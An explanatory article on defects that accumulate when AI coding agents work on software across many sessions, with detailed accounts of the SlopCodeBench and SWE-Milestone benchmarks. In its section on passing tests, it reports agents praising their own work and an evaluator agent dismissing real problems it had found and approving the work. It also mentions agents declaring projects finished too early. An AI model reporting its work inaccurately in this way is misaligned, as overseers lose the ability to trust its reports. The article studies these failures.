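# Hidden defects that accumulate when AI agents build software over many sessions

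## What hidden defects are and how agents build software over many sessions

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Programmers and companies now give these agents whole projects that last days or weeks, which the agents work on in sessions. A session is one run of an agent with its own working memory. The next session normally inherits the code but not that memory. A hidden defect is a fault or weakness in the code that the checks run at the time did not reveal. It stays in the code, and later sessions build on it. Research on how fast these defects accumulate, and how they affect whoever works on the code next, is fairly new.

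### One project, session by session

In an invented example, a volunteer at a neighbourhood tool library asks an agent to build a web application with member accounts, loans, returns, reminder emails and a late fee of 50 cents a day. The agent's model runs inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, instructions, test results and notes from earlier sessions. In the first session, the model turns the request into a list of features, writes code for a few of them, runs it and fixes the errors. It then writes some tests, and once they pass, it saves a commit (a snapshot of the code with a short description), adds a few lines to a notes file and stops.

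Two days later the volunteer asks for loan renewals, and a new session starts. The model's context window, the limited text it can take in at once, holds only the new instruction and whatever the harness adds. The model can learn about the earlier work only by reading the code, the commit descriptions and the notes. Suppose that in the first session the model made due dates skip Sundays because the library is closed then, and nobody wrote the reason down. The rule is still in the code, as an odd-looking line with no explanation.

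On a project with several contributors, the agent would usually open a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into the project. The rest of the cycle is the same.

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), an engineering post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares building software over many sessions to a project staffed by engineers on shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Without special measures, Anthropic's agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess at half-written, undocumented code. Others, later in a project, saw that a lot already worked and declared the job finished. Anthropic's remedy was to have an agent use the first session to write a setup script, a progress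 log and a long feature list (over 200 entries for a copy of the company's own chat site, all initially marked as failing). In every later session, the agent has to make incremental progress and leave the code tidy enough for someone else to start on.

The boundary between sessions has since become a little less clear. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in one continuous session for a whole build, with the harness summarising older parts of the conversation as the context window filled up. But a summary loses detail too, and a program used for years will pass through many sessions, however long each one is.

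### Three kinds of hidden defect

In the renewals session, the agent rewrites the function that computes due dates and drops the odd-looking line about Sundays. Members whose loans fall due on a Sunday now pay for a day when they could not have returned anything. This is a regression, which is behaviour that worked until a later change broke it. A test of the Sunday rule would have caught it within seconds, but no agent had written one. Researchers can find regressions afterwards if they keep their own tests for every earlier feature. An inherited failure is a test of earlier work that already fails in the code from which a new task starts.

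Other faults were there from the start. When a member of the tool library returns two late tools at once, the program charges for only one. It has done so since the first session, but every test passes because each one covers the return of a single tool. Anthropic describes a real case in a larger program. An engineer asked a single agent to build a program for making retro video games, with editors and a playable test mode. The program looked about right when opened. In play mode, the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to anything, because the code linking them to the running game did not work. Nothing the user could see showed where the fault was.

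The last kind is a defect in the program's structure, which can exist even when the program works correctly. Agents in three sessions have each written their own copy of the late-fee calculation, for the returns page, the reminder email and the monthly statement. All three give the right amount. Then the library raises the fee to one euro, and the agent in the next session updates only the first two copies, so the monthly statements still use the old fee. The duplication had lowered the program's maintainability, which is how easily whoever works on the code next can understand, correct and extend it. Replacing the three copies with one shared function would have been refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.

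*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, gives a subtler structural example, also invented. The design of a web shop requires all database access to go through one dedicated layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent adds a cache, a store of saved results, and fills it by querying the database directly from another part of the program. The catalogue gets faster and the code passes the existing tests. A reviewer looking at the changed lines sees a new import and a query, neither of them alarming. But the shop now has a second route to its data, and if a later session adds an access check to the official layer, the check won't cover that route.

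Better tests could have exposed the Sunday regression and the uncharged second tool, but no test of the program's output would have exposed the three fee calculations while all three gave the same results. Experiments therefore have to measure structure in other ways, such as counting duplicated lines or computing cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A fee function with no conditions scores 1; adding an exemption for pensioners and another for public holidays raises the score to 3. A high score need not mean bad code, since some problems have many cases. A more direct but more expensive method is to give the code to another agent and see whether the next change goes worse.

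### How much a passing test suite establishes

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one small part of a program with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For the tool library, it might check that a drill three days late costs €1.50. Continuous integration means running the tests automatically on every change, usually on a server that blocks a merge if any test fails. Hidden tests are scoring tests that the agent never sees, which prevents it from writing code that fits the test cases and little else. According to *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the practice of pairing reported problems in real software projects with hidden tests began with SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2024.

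The €1.50 test shows that the program calculates the right fee for one tool that is three days late, in whatever state the program was in when the test ran. Its behaviour in other cases has to be inferred. The inference is usually sound, since four days will very likely work if three do, but it gets weaker as conditions combine. A program whose behaviour depends on 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 500 tests that each try one of them cover less than 0.05%. Testing is still useful because most of the remaining combinations behave alike or never occur, but passing tests don't show which of the untried ones matter. Continuous integration runs the same tests more often, which helps catch new faults in the behaviour they already cover but doesn't increase coverage.

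When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can misread the instruction the same way in both. A separate checker helps but still misses some defects. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, so it added a second agent that clicked through the running application as a user would. In early runs, this evaluator found real problems but then dismissed them and approved the work. Several rounds of adjustment made it much stricter, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. These are one engineer's observations on a handful of applications, so they do not establish how often checkers miss defects.

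### Debt, aging and what agents change

Programmers knew long before language models that software can satisfy its users and still become harder to change. The usual name for this, technical debt, comes from a comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds up development if a rewrite soon repays it, but until then, all the time spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. The term now means the extra work that a shortcut in today's code adds to later changes. Cunningham's immature code worked, and the customer could be perfectly happy with it, but it made the programmers' work harder.

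Meir Lehman had stated a similar law in 1980. In the version *Technical debt* reproduces, a program under continual change grows more complex and its structure deteriorates unless someone works to prevent it. David Parnas named two causes of decline in his 1994 essay *Software Aging*. Owners may fail to adapt a program as needs change, or people who do not understand its original design may change it. Parnas called the second cause "ignorant surgery", which fairly describes what the renewals session did to the Sunday rule.

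The mechanism is old, since human teams also forget things and lose staff, but the conditions are more extreme with agents. Everyone on Cunningham's small team kept at least a general knowledge of the whole program, roughly four megabytes of source code, so they knew where their technical debt was. When an agent's session ends, the reasons for its decisions are lost unless it wrote them down. A colleague can ask a human author what a strange line is for, but a new session of the same model can only guess from the same files. *Beyond the 'Diff'* gives the example of a delay loop in old code that looks pointless but prevents a rare timing error. An agent removes it, the tests pass, and the program fails months later under load. The paper calls the general drift "agentic entropy", a series of changes that are each correct locally but together erode the design. It argues this through examples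 and does not measure how often it happens.

Agents make the problem larger by working quickly and making many changes. On tasks they complete, they are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. More changes per week create more chances to leave a defect and less time to notice it before the next change builds on it. People's understanding of the code also tends to fall behind. But speed could also help, because Cunningham's remedy for technical debt was to rewrite the code promptly, and agents can rewrite code quickly. Only experiments can show whether they do so, either on their own or when told to.

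### Longer tasks, and what resetting the code leaves out

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, not by how long the agent runs. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR was still warning that its tasks could not support figures above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

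The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

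Figures from everyday work are far lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the working-week figure uses, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The kind of task probably explains part of the gap. The tasks in METR's earlier set are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and the human times come from people new to the material. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is graded holistically instead of automatically. That drop is consistent with hidden defects in some of the work that passes automatic checks, although holistic grading picks up other shortcomings too.

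A longer horizon would not show whether defects accumulate across tasks, because METR's six runs of each task are independent. An agent that spends a simulated week on one task can run into its own earlier mistakes during that week, but no later task starts from the code it leaves behind. Most coding benchmarks work the same way. Deng and colleagues point out that even benchmarks that ask for an entire program evaluate each task "in isolation on a reset codebase".

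Suppose a benchmark takes 20 successive changes from the history of a real project. If it resets the code between tasks, the agent starts task 12 from the version the project's human developers had at that point. If it carries the code forward, the agent starts task 12 from its own result after task 11. If each task independently has a 5% chance of leaving a hidden defect, the chance that the code contains at least one after 20 tasks carried forward is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A benchmark that resets the code could measure the 5% quite accurately, given good hidden tests, and the 64% could be calculated from it. But it can't measure whether the rate changes as the agent builds on its own work. If earlier defects make later work harder, the true rate at task 20 might be 15%, and the benchmark would still measure 5% because its task 20 starts from code without the agent's earlier defects.

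The difference seems large. Deng and colleagues report scores above 80% on isolated tasks and at most 38.03% when agents had to keep building on their own earlier work. But carrying the code forward makes scores harder to interpret. After a few tasks, two agents are no longer working on the same program, and a low score on task 12 may come from a mistake in that task or in an earlier one, such as task 3.

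## SlopCodeBench: code structure when agents keep extending their own programs

SlopCodeBench is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. "Slop" is slang for bloated, careless output from AI models. The benchmark scores whether each version of a program works and measures how the code's structure changes between versions. The current version of the benchmark has 36 problems, ranging from a backup scheduler to a route planner for the video game EVE Online. Gabriel Orlanski, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, leads the project, with support from the data company Snorkel AI and two US government agencies. Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), an article based on an interview with Orlanski, describes developers' growing frustration that models can write code but can't maintain a codebase.

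### From one checkpoint to the next

In each SlopCodeBench problem, an agent builds a program in three to eight stages, called checkpoints. The benchmark has 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes the program from scratch, following a written specification. At each later one, the agent starts a new session with an extended specification and the code from the previous checkpoint. The test system wipes the session data, shell history and installed packages between checkpoints.

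The specifications cover only what a user of the program could observe, such as its commands, inputs and outputs, and don't prescribe files, functions or any other internal structure. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's web page, explains that even a suggested function signature would hide the design decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure. The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. Scoring depends only on the program's output, after a clean-up step removes trivial differences such as extra spaces. In principle agents could use any language, but the published runs are all in Python.

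In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must search a folder of Python files for an exact text, such as "TODO:", or for a regular expression (a pattern of characters), and print the file, line and column of each match. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ and allows each search rule to be limited to certain languages. A tool that searches plain text can still do this with a few more file extensions and a language filter.

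At the third checkpoint, a rule can be a fragment of code with placeholders. For example, `$X == $X` finds every place where a program compares something with itself. A placeholder stands for a whole element of code, such as a function call with all its arguments, and the tool has to report what each one matched. Searching plain text is not enough for this, so the tool has to parse three languages. Later checkpoints add support for more languages and automatic rewriting of the matches, including a policy for rewrites that conflict.

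If an agent kept the matching code separate from the rest of the tool at the first checkpoint, it can add a new kind of matcher at the third. Otherwise, it has to restructure the code or add another branch. In one solution, the agent kept adding branches, and by the fifth checkpoint a single function, `find_matches_in_file`, had grown to 117 lines and contained nearly all the program's branching. It handled exact text, regular expressions, code patterns and a later feature that limits a search to certain parts of the code.

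### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The first structural score, erosion, is meant to capture this kind of build-up. It gives every function a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines, not counting blank lines and comments (SLOC):

mass = CC × √SLOC

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of all functions with CC > 10 ÷ mass of all functions

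Because of the square root, length counts for less than branching. Doubling a function's complexity doubles its mass, while doubling its length adds about 41%.

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 4 × √16 = 16. The second has a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, for a mass of 30, and the third has a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, for a mass of 84. Only the third is above the threshold, so erosion is 84/130, or 0.65. An agent then adds a feature by putting more branches into the third function, which increases its complexity to 18 and its length to 81 lines. Its mass becomes 162, and erosion rises to 162/208, or 0.78. If the agent had written the feature as a few small functions instead, erosion would have fallen.

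The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines of code

A pattern-matching tool flags wasteful lines using 205 rules. One rule catches `a < b and b < c`, which can be shortened to `a < b < c` in Python. Duplicated lines are those in blocks that repeat the structure of another block. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so a 1,000-line program with 150 wasteful lines and 120 duplicated lines, including 30 that are both, has a verbosity of 0.24.

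### Low erosion without a better design

The threshold makes erosion easy to lower. Suppose an agent splits the 81-line function from the example in half, leaving one function with a complexity of 9 and another with 10. The program still has all 17 branches, and anyone following the logic now has to read two functions instead of one. But erosion drops from 0.78 to zero because no function is above 10. A small change can also raise erosion sharply. If the third function had a complexity of 10 and 49 lines, erosion would be zero, and one more `and` in one of its conditions would raise it to 0.63.

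*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested the effect of giving agents complexity measurements on 35 of the benchmark's problems. After each code change, the harness listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. Other runs got the same general advice about code quality without the measurements. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models, including one that reached about 0.70 with the advice alone. The final programs did not pass detectably more of the hidden tests.

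To find out how much of the drop came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the drop remained, so most of the improvement in the score seems to come from splitting. (The fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, already had very low erosion with the advice alone.) A well-chosen split does help a reader, and the three models' programs also had 14–21% fewer branches in total. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions from two of the models and judged that 17 had divided the code into meaningful, testable parts, but the erosion score can't distinguish those 17 from the other three.

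Erosion also doesn't depend on where in the program the complexity is. A complicated checksum routine that nobody will touch again adds as much to it as an equally complicated function that every future change has to edit. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had agents make the same 60 changes to two versions of a web application. In one, built on the common Spring framework, a new business rule usually went into an existing piece of code. In the other, built on a framework called OfficeFloor, each rule became its own function. When the agents got only the change requests, the OfficeFloor version had slightly more erosion, 0.13 against 0.09, though the difference was within the noise. But in the Spring version, 62% of the mass above the threshold was in the one class that every change had to edit, and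 in the OfficeFloor version none of it was.

Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor and has a stake in a measure that favours it. The study's own measures of comprehension, cost and time were better for the version with the concentrated code. The score does ignore where complexity is located, so the objection to it is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that spreading complexity out makes later work easier.

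### Results for 15 models

Orlanski's team tested 15 models, most of them in their makers' own harnesses:

- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5
- Cursor's Composer 2
- the Chinese models GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7

None of them solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, with 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). A strict pass means the program passes every hidden test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those it failed at least one earlier test. Those failures could be regressions or faults that had been there from the start. At 131 checkpoints (67%), it passed at least the core tests of the new features.

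The strict score is harsh and not a good way to detect decline, because a program that mishandles one edge case at the first checkpoint fails every later checkpoint until an agent happens to fix the fault. The agents never see which tests they failed. GPT-5.5 had 29 strict passes, fewer than the 36 first checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion is a share of the total, so a program's growth alone doesn't raise it. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

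Claude Opus 4.7's solution to the forge problem, a command-line tool for managing shared computing resources, shows how this can happen. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and the model had replaced the library with a handwritten loop. For each of seven options, the loop had one branch for the form `--role admin` and a nearly identical one for `--role=admin`. The model never wrote a shared helper, so changing how the program reads options means editing 14 branches.

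This kind of copying caused most of the rise in verbosity. Across all the runs, structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents' line-by-line habits stayed about the same, but they repeated more existing blocks of code.

The average cost of a checkpoint also rose by a factor of 2.2 over the course of a problem. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since later sessions have more code to read. The cost of the next checkpoint correlated much more strongly with a program's length (0.50) than with its erosion (0.17), and erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed.

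Much stronger models have come out since. By late November 2026, the best strict score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was 16.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. It passed 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed the core tests at 74% of checkpoints, but its strict score was 14.3%. These gains are small for models that can finish tasks of about a working week. Chapados and colleagues consider pass rates on the benchmark close to saturated, since even the four small models in their experiment passed roughly 67–78% of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint. The models may keep overlooking the same edge cases, or some tests may check behaviour that the specifications leave open, but the published scores don't show which.

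The structural scores have changed more, but not all of them have improved. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.16 at the highest effort, half of GPT-5.5's 0.32, but its erosion was 0.56, slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 0.49. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had the highest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.79. More effort seems to improve code structure. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at the highest setting, and its verbosity fell from 0.35 to 0.24. However, its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17, and its strict score slipped to 12.8%. The leaderboard gives one average for each run, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from checkpoint to checkpoint.

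### Are human projects any better?

Orlanski's team calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each, 13,667 in all.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
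| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them, Hugging Face's Transformers library, contains repeated code because it keeps a separate file for each type of model, so a high score isn't always a sign of carelessness. Some recent human commits probably contain AI-written code, but the median verbosity of commits from before and after ChatGPT's release differs by only about 0.01, too little to affect the comparison much.

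The two groups may not be comparable, because the agents' programs are new and small, and in a small program one complex function can dominate the score. Suppose a program has a 100-line main function with a complexity of 30, plus 20 simple functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 3. Its erosion is 300/480, or 0.63. With 200 simple functions around the same main function, erosion would be 0.14. Large projects also tend to have more large functions, so the real effect must be weaker than in this example.

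Experiments on existing software suggest that the code agents start from matters a lot. In another part of the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents updated published Python projects to their next release. The projects started with an average erosion of 0.33, almost exactly the human average, and it changed by less than 0.001 when the agents had only the general advice on quality. One update touches only a small part of a big project, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the new code. The Spring application in the experiment by Sagenschneider is more informative, because the 60 changes accounted for more than a third of the final program's cyclomatic complexity. Its final erosion was still only about 0.09. Java code often consists of many tiny methods, which keeps the score down, but the agents also had an existing structure to follow, whereas on SlopCodeBench they have to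 invent one.

Some evidence suggests that size does not explain the gap. GitHub repositories with fewer than 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for those with more than 10,000. If small projects were naturally much more eroded, the first group's erosion should have been closer to that of the agents' programs. However, stars measure popularity, and a project with few stars can be large and old.

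The growth rates are even harder to compare. A checkpoint can add a large part of a program's features, whereas two sampled commits from a mature project may be months apart and still differ in only a small fraction of the code. The two groups also had different goals. The standard prompt told the agents to write a program that fully meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Human maintainers expect to maintain their code for years. A fairer test would have programmers work through the same specifications under the same instructions. Without that test, the comparison shows that these agents' programs are structurally worse than typical maintained software, but not that people would have done better at the same job.

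### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski's team tried two prompts on three OpenAI models to see whether agents would write less eroded code if asked to. The "anti-slop" prompt asked for well-organised code and listed things to avoid, including huge functions, heavy nesting, needless error checks, trivial wrappers and "a ton of helper methods". The last item should discourage agents from simply splitting functions up. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution, check it thoroughly and then refactor.

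| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
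| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner, and the anti-slop prompt had the larger effect. It cut average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and brought GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below the human average of 0.34. For at least these two models, much of the gap with human repositories therefore came from the instructions rather than from an inability to write better-structured code.

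The improvement appeared at the first checkpoint, but in most cases the code then declined about as fast as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that got better from start to finish. The reason isn't clear from this result, since the same prompt didn't stop the decline in either the older GPT-5.3 Codex or the newer GPT-5.5.

The two prompts made the code cleaner but raised the cost of a checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. The strict score fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first, or about five and seven checkpoints out of 196. Most of the loss comes from GPT-5.5, which went from 29 strict passes to 18 and 16, respectively. The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, which cover the main features, rose by 0.8 points with plan-first but fell for all three models with anti-slop. The agents may have spent effort on tidying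 code that would otherwise have gone into edge cases, or refactoring may have broken some edge cases.

The agents in this trial got the advice once per checkpoint, at the start of a session. Chapados and colleagues repeated their advice after nearly every code change. Even without any measurements, the repeated advice lowered erosion at the final checkpoint for all four models, though how much it helped depended heavily on the model. With the same repeated advice, average final erosion was 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna.

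## SWE-Milestone: broken features across a series of dependent tasks

SWE-Milestone is a benchmark in which agents make a long series of changes to established open-source software. Each agent takes over a project with 48,000 to 476,000 lines of code and thousands of tests of working features, whereas agents on SlopCodeBench start from scratch. The benchmark measures how much new functionality the agent adds and how much existing functionality it breaks. Deng and colleagues first released it under the name EvoClaw.

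### Turning project histories into milestones

The seven projects are the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the search tool ripgrep, the command shell Nushell, the music server Navidrome, the chat client Element Web, and two frameworks for networked services, go-zero and Apache Dubbo. Deng and colleagues took the history between two releases of each project and divided it into milestones, groups of commits that serve one development goal. One go-zero milestone upgrades the library that the project uses to access the Redis database to a new major version. The upgrade changes import paths, function signatures and how the code that logs slow queries is attached.

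Each task in SWE-Milestone is a milestone, a group of related commits, because many single commits only fix a typo and a whole release combines hundreds of changes. DeepCommit, a pipeline of agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, looks for commits that many later ones build on and groups related commits around each of them. It then works out which milestones depend on which. Most dependencies come from the line history, where a commit depends on an earlier one if it edits lines from that commit. Finally, the pipeline rebuilds the project in dependency order and checks that each stage compiles and that its tests can run. The benchmark has 98 scored milestones with 109 dependencies between them. The original developers' solution to a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files on average, and Deng and colleagues estimate that most milestones would take a person one to three days.

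The agent gets a specification of each milestone, averaging about 1,350 words. A model drafted the specifications from the real changes. Human annotators then corrected them, in part by having a strong agent try each milestone on its own and adding any information it could not have inferred.

Agents attempt the same milestones in two ways. In the isolated runs, the test system resets the code to the original developers' version before each milestone. In the continuous runs, the agent starts from the earlier release and carries its own code forward through every milestone. A queue lists the milestones whose prerequisites are finished. When the agent submits a milestone, the test system scores a snapshot of the code and unlocks the milestones that depend on that one, even if the submission is faulty. The agent can't resubmit a milestone, but it can fix earlier errors while working on a later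 one.

A continuous run is one long session in which the harness summarises the older parts, so the agent keeps some memory of its earlier tasks, unlike on SlopCodeBench.

### Recall, precision and score

Each milestone has two sets of tests. The required tests fail before the change and pass with the original developers' solution. There are 17 of them on average. The old tests, about 6,200 on average, pass before the change and should still pass afterwards. Recall measures how much of the new functionality works, and precision weighs the tests the agent fixed against the ones it broke:

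recall = required tests fixed ÷ all required tests

precision = (required tests fixed + 1) ÷ (required tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The extra 1 keeps precision defined when an agent neither fixes nor breaks anything. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value, so an agent that breaks a lot can't make up for it by adding every feature.

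Suppose an agent fixes 15 of 17 required tests and breaks 30 old ones. Its recall is 15/17, or 0.88, its precision is 16/46, or 0.35, and its score is 0.50. The broken tests are less than 0.5% of some 6,200 old tests, but precision compares them with the 15 fixed tests, not the thousands that still pass. If the same feature had 100 required tests and the agent fixed 88, breaking the same 30 tests would give a precision of 0.75 and a score of 0.81. Milestones in Dubbo have about one required test on average. An agent that fixes one required test and breaks three old ones gets a precision of 0.40.

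The number of broken tests is also a poor guide to the number of faults, since one wrong line in a shared function can make 30 tests fail. A low precision therefore means that the agent broke many tests for each one it fixed, but most of the program may still work.

The benchmark's stricter measure, the resolve rate, is the share of milestones at which all required tests and all old tests pass.

### Isolated and continuous results

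Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in 15 combinations of model and harness. These are some of the results from the continuous runs:

| Model | Harness | Score | Recall | Precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenHands | 38.03% | 55.21% | 37.33% | 8.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.29% | 56.32% | 37.84% | 11.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 29.58% | 47.63% | 29.62% | 5.88% |
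| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 28.88% | 49.70% | 27.81% | 9.58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 24.25% | 32.70% | 25.46% | 13.37% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Codex CLI | 13.46% | 26.65% | 12.65% | 4.78% |

The best continuous score was 38.03%, whereas the leading models scored more than 80% on isolated milestones. Gemini 3 Pro had the best resolve rate, 13.37%, but a middling score. Most of the milestones that agents fully resolved came early in the series and had few prerequisites.

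The drop was largest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% in sequence. The library's large test suite may partly explain this. A scikit-learn milestone has about 22,300 old tests on average, compared with about 1,060 for ripgrep, so its tests are more likely to detect the same amount of damage.

The isolated score is high partly by design, because the annotators revised the specifications until strong models typically reached 80% to 90%. It is a good check that the milestones are solvable, but we can infer little from it about how agents would do on ordinary, less polished requests. Continuous runs also differ from isolated ones in the length of the conversation as well as the state of the code. A very long conversation might by itself hurt an agent's work, so separating the two effects requires a paired test that changes only the starting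 code.

The models may also have seen these projects in training, including the original solutions. Deng and colleagues consider the effect on the models' ranking limited because the models' scores differ so much. The effect on the drop could be larger, because a memorised solution fits the original code better than code an agent has altered over 10 milestones. Memory could therefore help more in the isolated runs and make the drop look bigger than it is.

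The method needs a large, reliable test suite, so it excludes poorly tested software, where regressions are hardest to notice. DeepCommit also drops many commits that have few connections to others. In scikit-learn, it kept 201 of the 373 commits that a human annotator had sorted into milestones. The benchmark therefore over-represents closely connected changes, where an early mistake can spread easily.

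### New features keep coming while regressions pile up

Agents might do worse late in the series because they get worse at adding features or because they keep breaking old ones. Deng and colleagues added up recall and precision separately over each run. Cumulative recall grew in a nearly straight line, particularly for the stronger models, so late milestones contributed almost as much new functionality as early ones. Cumulative precision levelled off in every configuration they tested, as more and more of the old tests failed.

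Precision can fall this way even if an agent breaks tests at a constant rate. Suppose an agent fixes 15 required tests at every milestone, breaks 10 old tests each time and repairs none of them. If the broken tests count again at each later milestone, its precision is 16/26, or 0.62, at the first milestone, 0.24 at the fifth and 0.14 at the tenth. The levelling-off is therefore good evidence that damage accumulates, but not that agents cause new damage at a rising rate.

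Deng and colleagues also compared the number of turns (rounds of model output and tool use) that agents spent on a milestone within the series and in isolation. In the middle of the series, agents needed fewer turns than in isolation, at one point about 17% fewer, presumably because they already knew the project. Later they needed more, and near the end some kept reworking the code while others gave up early. Earlier defects may have made the later work harder, although a long conversation could have the same effect.

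Recall also suffered more than the straight line suggests. The models that scored above 80% on average in isolation must have had an average recall of at least 67%, because even with perfect precision, lower recall would put the score below 80%. In sequence, no model's recall exceeded 56.32%. The agents added features at a fairly steady rate in sequence, but that rate was lower than in isolation.

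In their *EvoClaw* blog post, Deng and Chen estimate that Opus 4.6 would level off at a score of about 45% however long the series went on. They fitted the curve y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is progress through the series and a is the ceiling. Any curve of this form with a positive b has a ceiling, so the fit can suggest where the ceiling is but can't show that there is one. The 45% figure is a rough guess because each project has only 9 to 23 milestones.

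### Following a broken test

To find out what happens to regressions, Deng and colleagues followed every test that broke during the runs of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code until it passed again or the run ended. They call the resulting record an error chain. They classified each event on a chain as one of five propagation types:

- **Root cause:** the original failure.
- **Induced:** a failure that spread from another chain through unrelated changes.
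- **Inherited:** a failure that came down from an earlier milestone.
- **Missing:** the test did not run at all.
- **Healed:** the test passes again.

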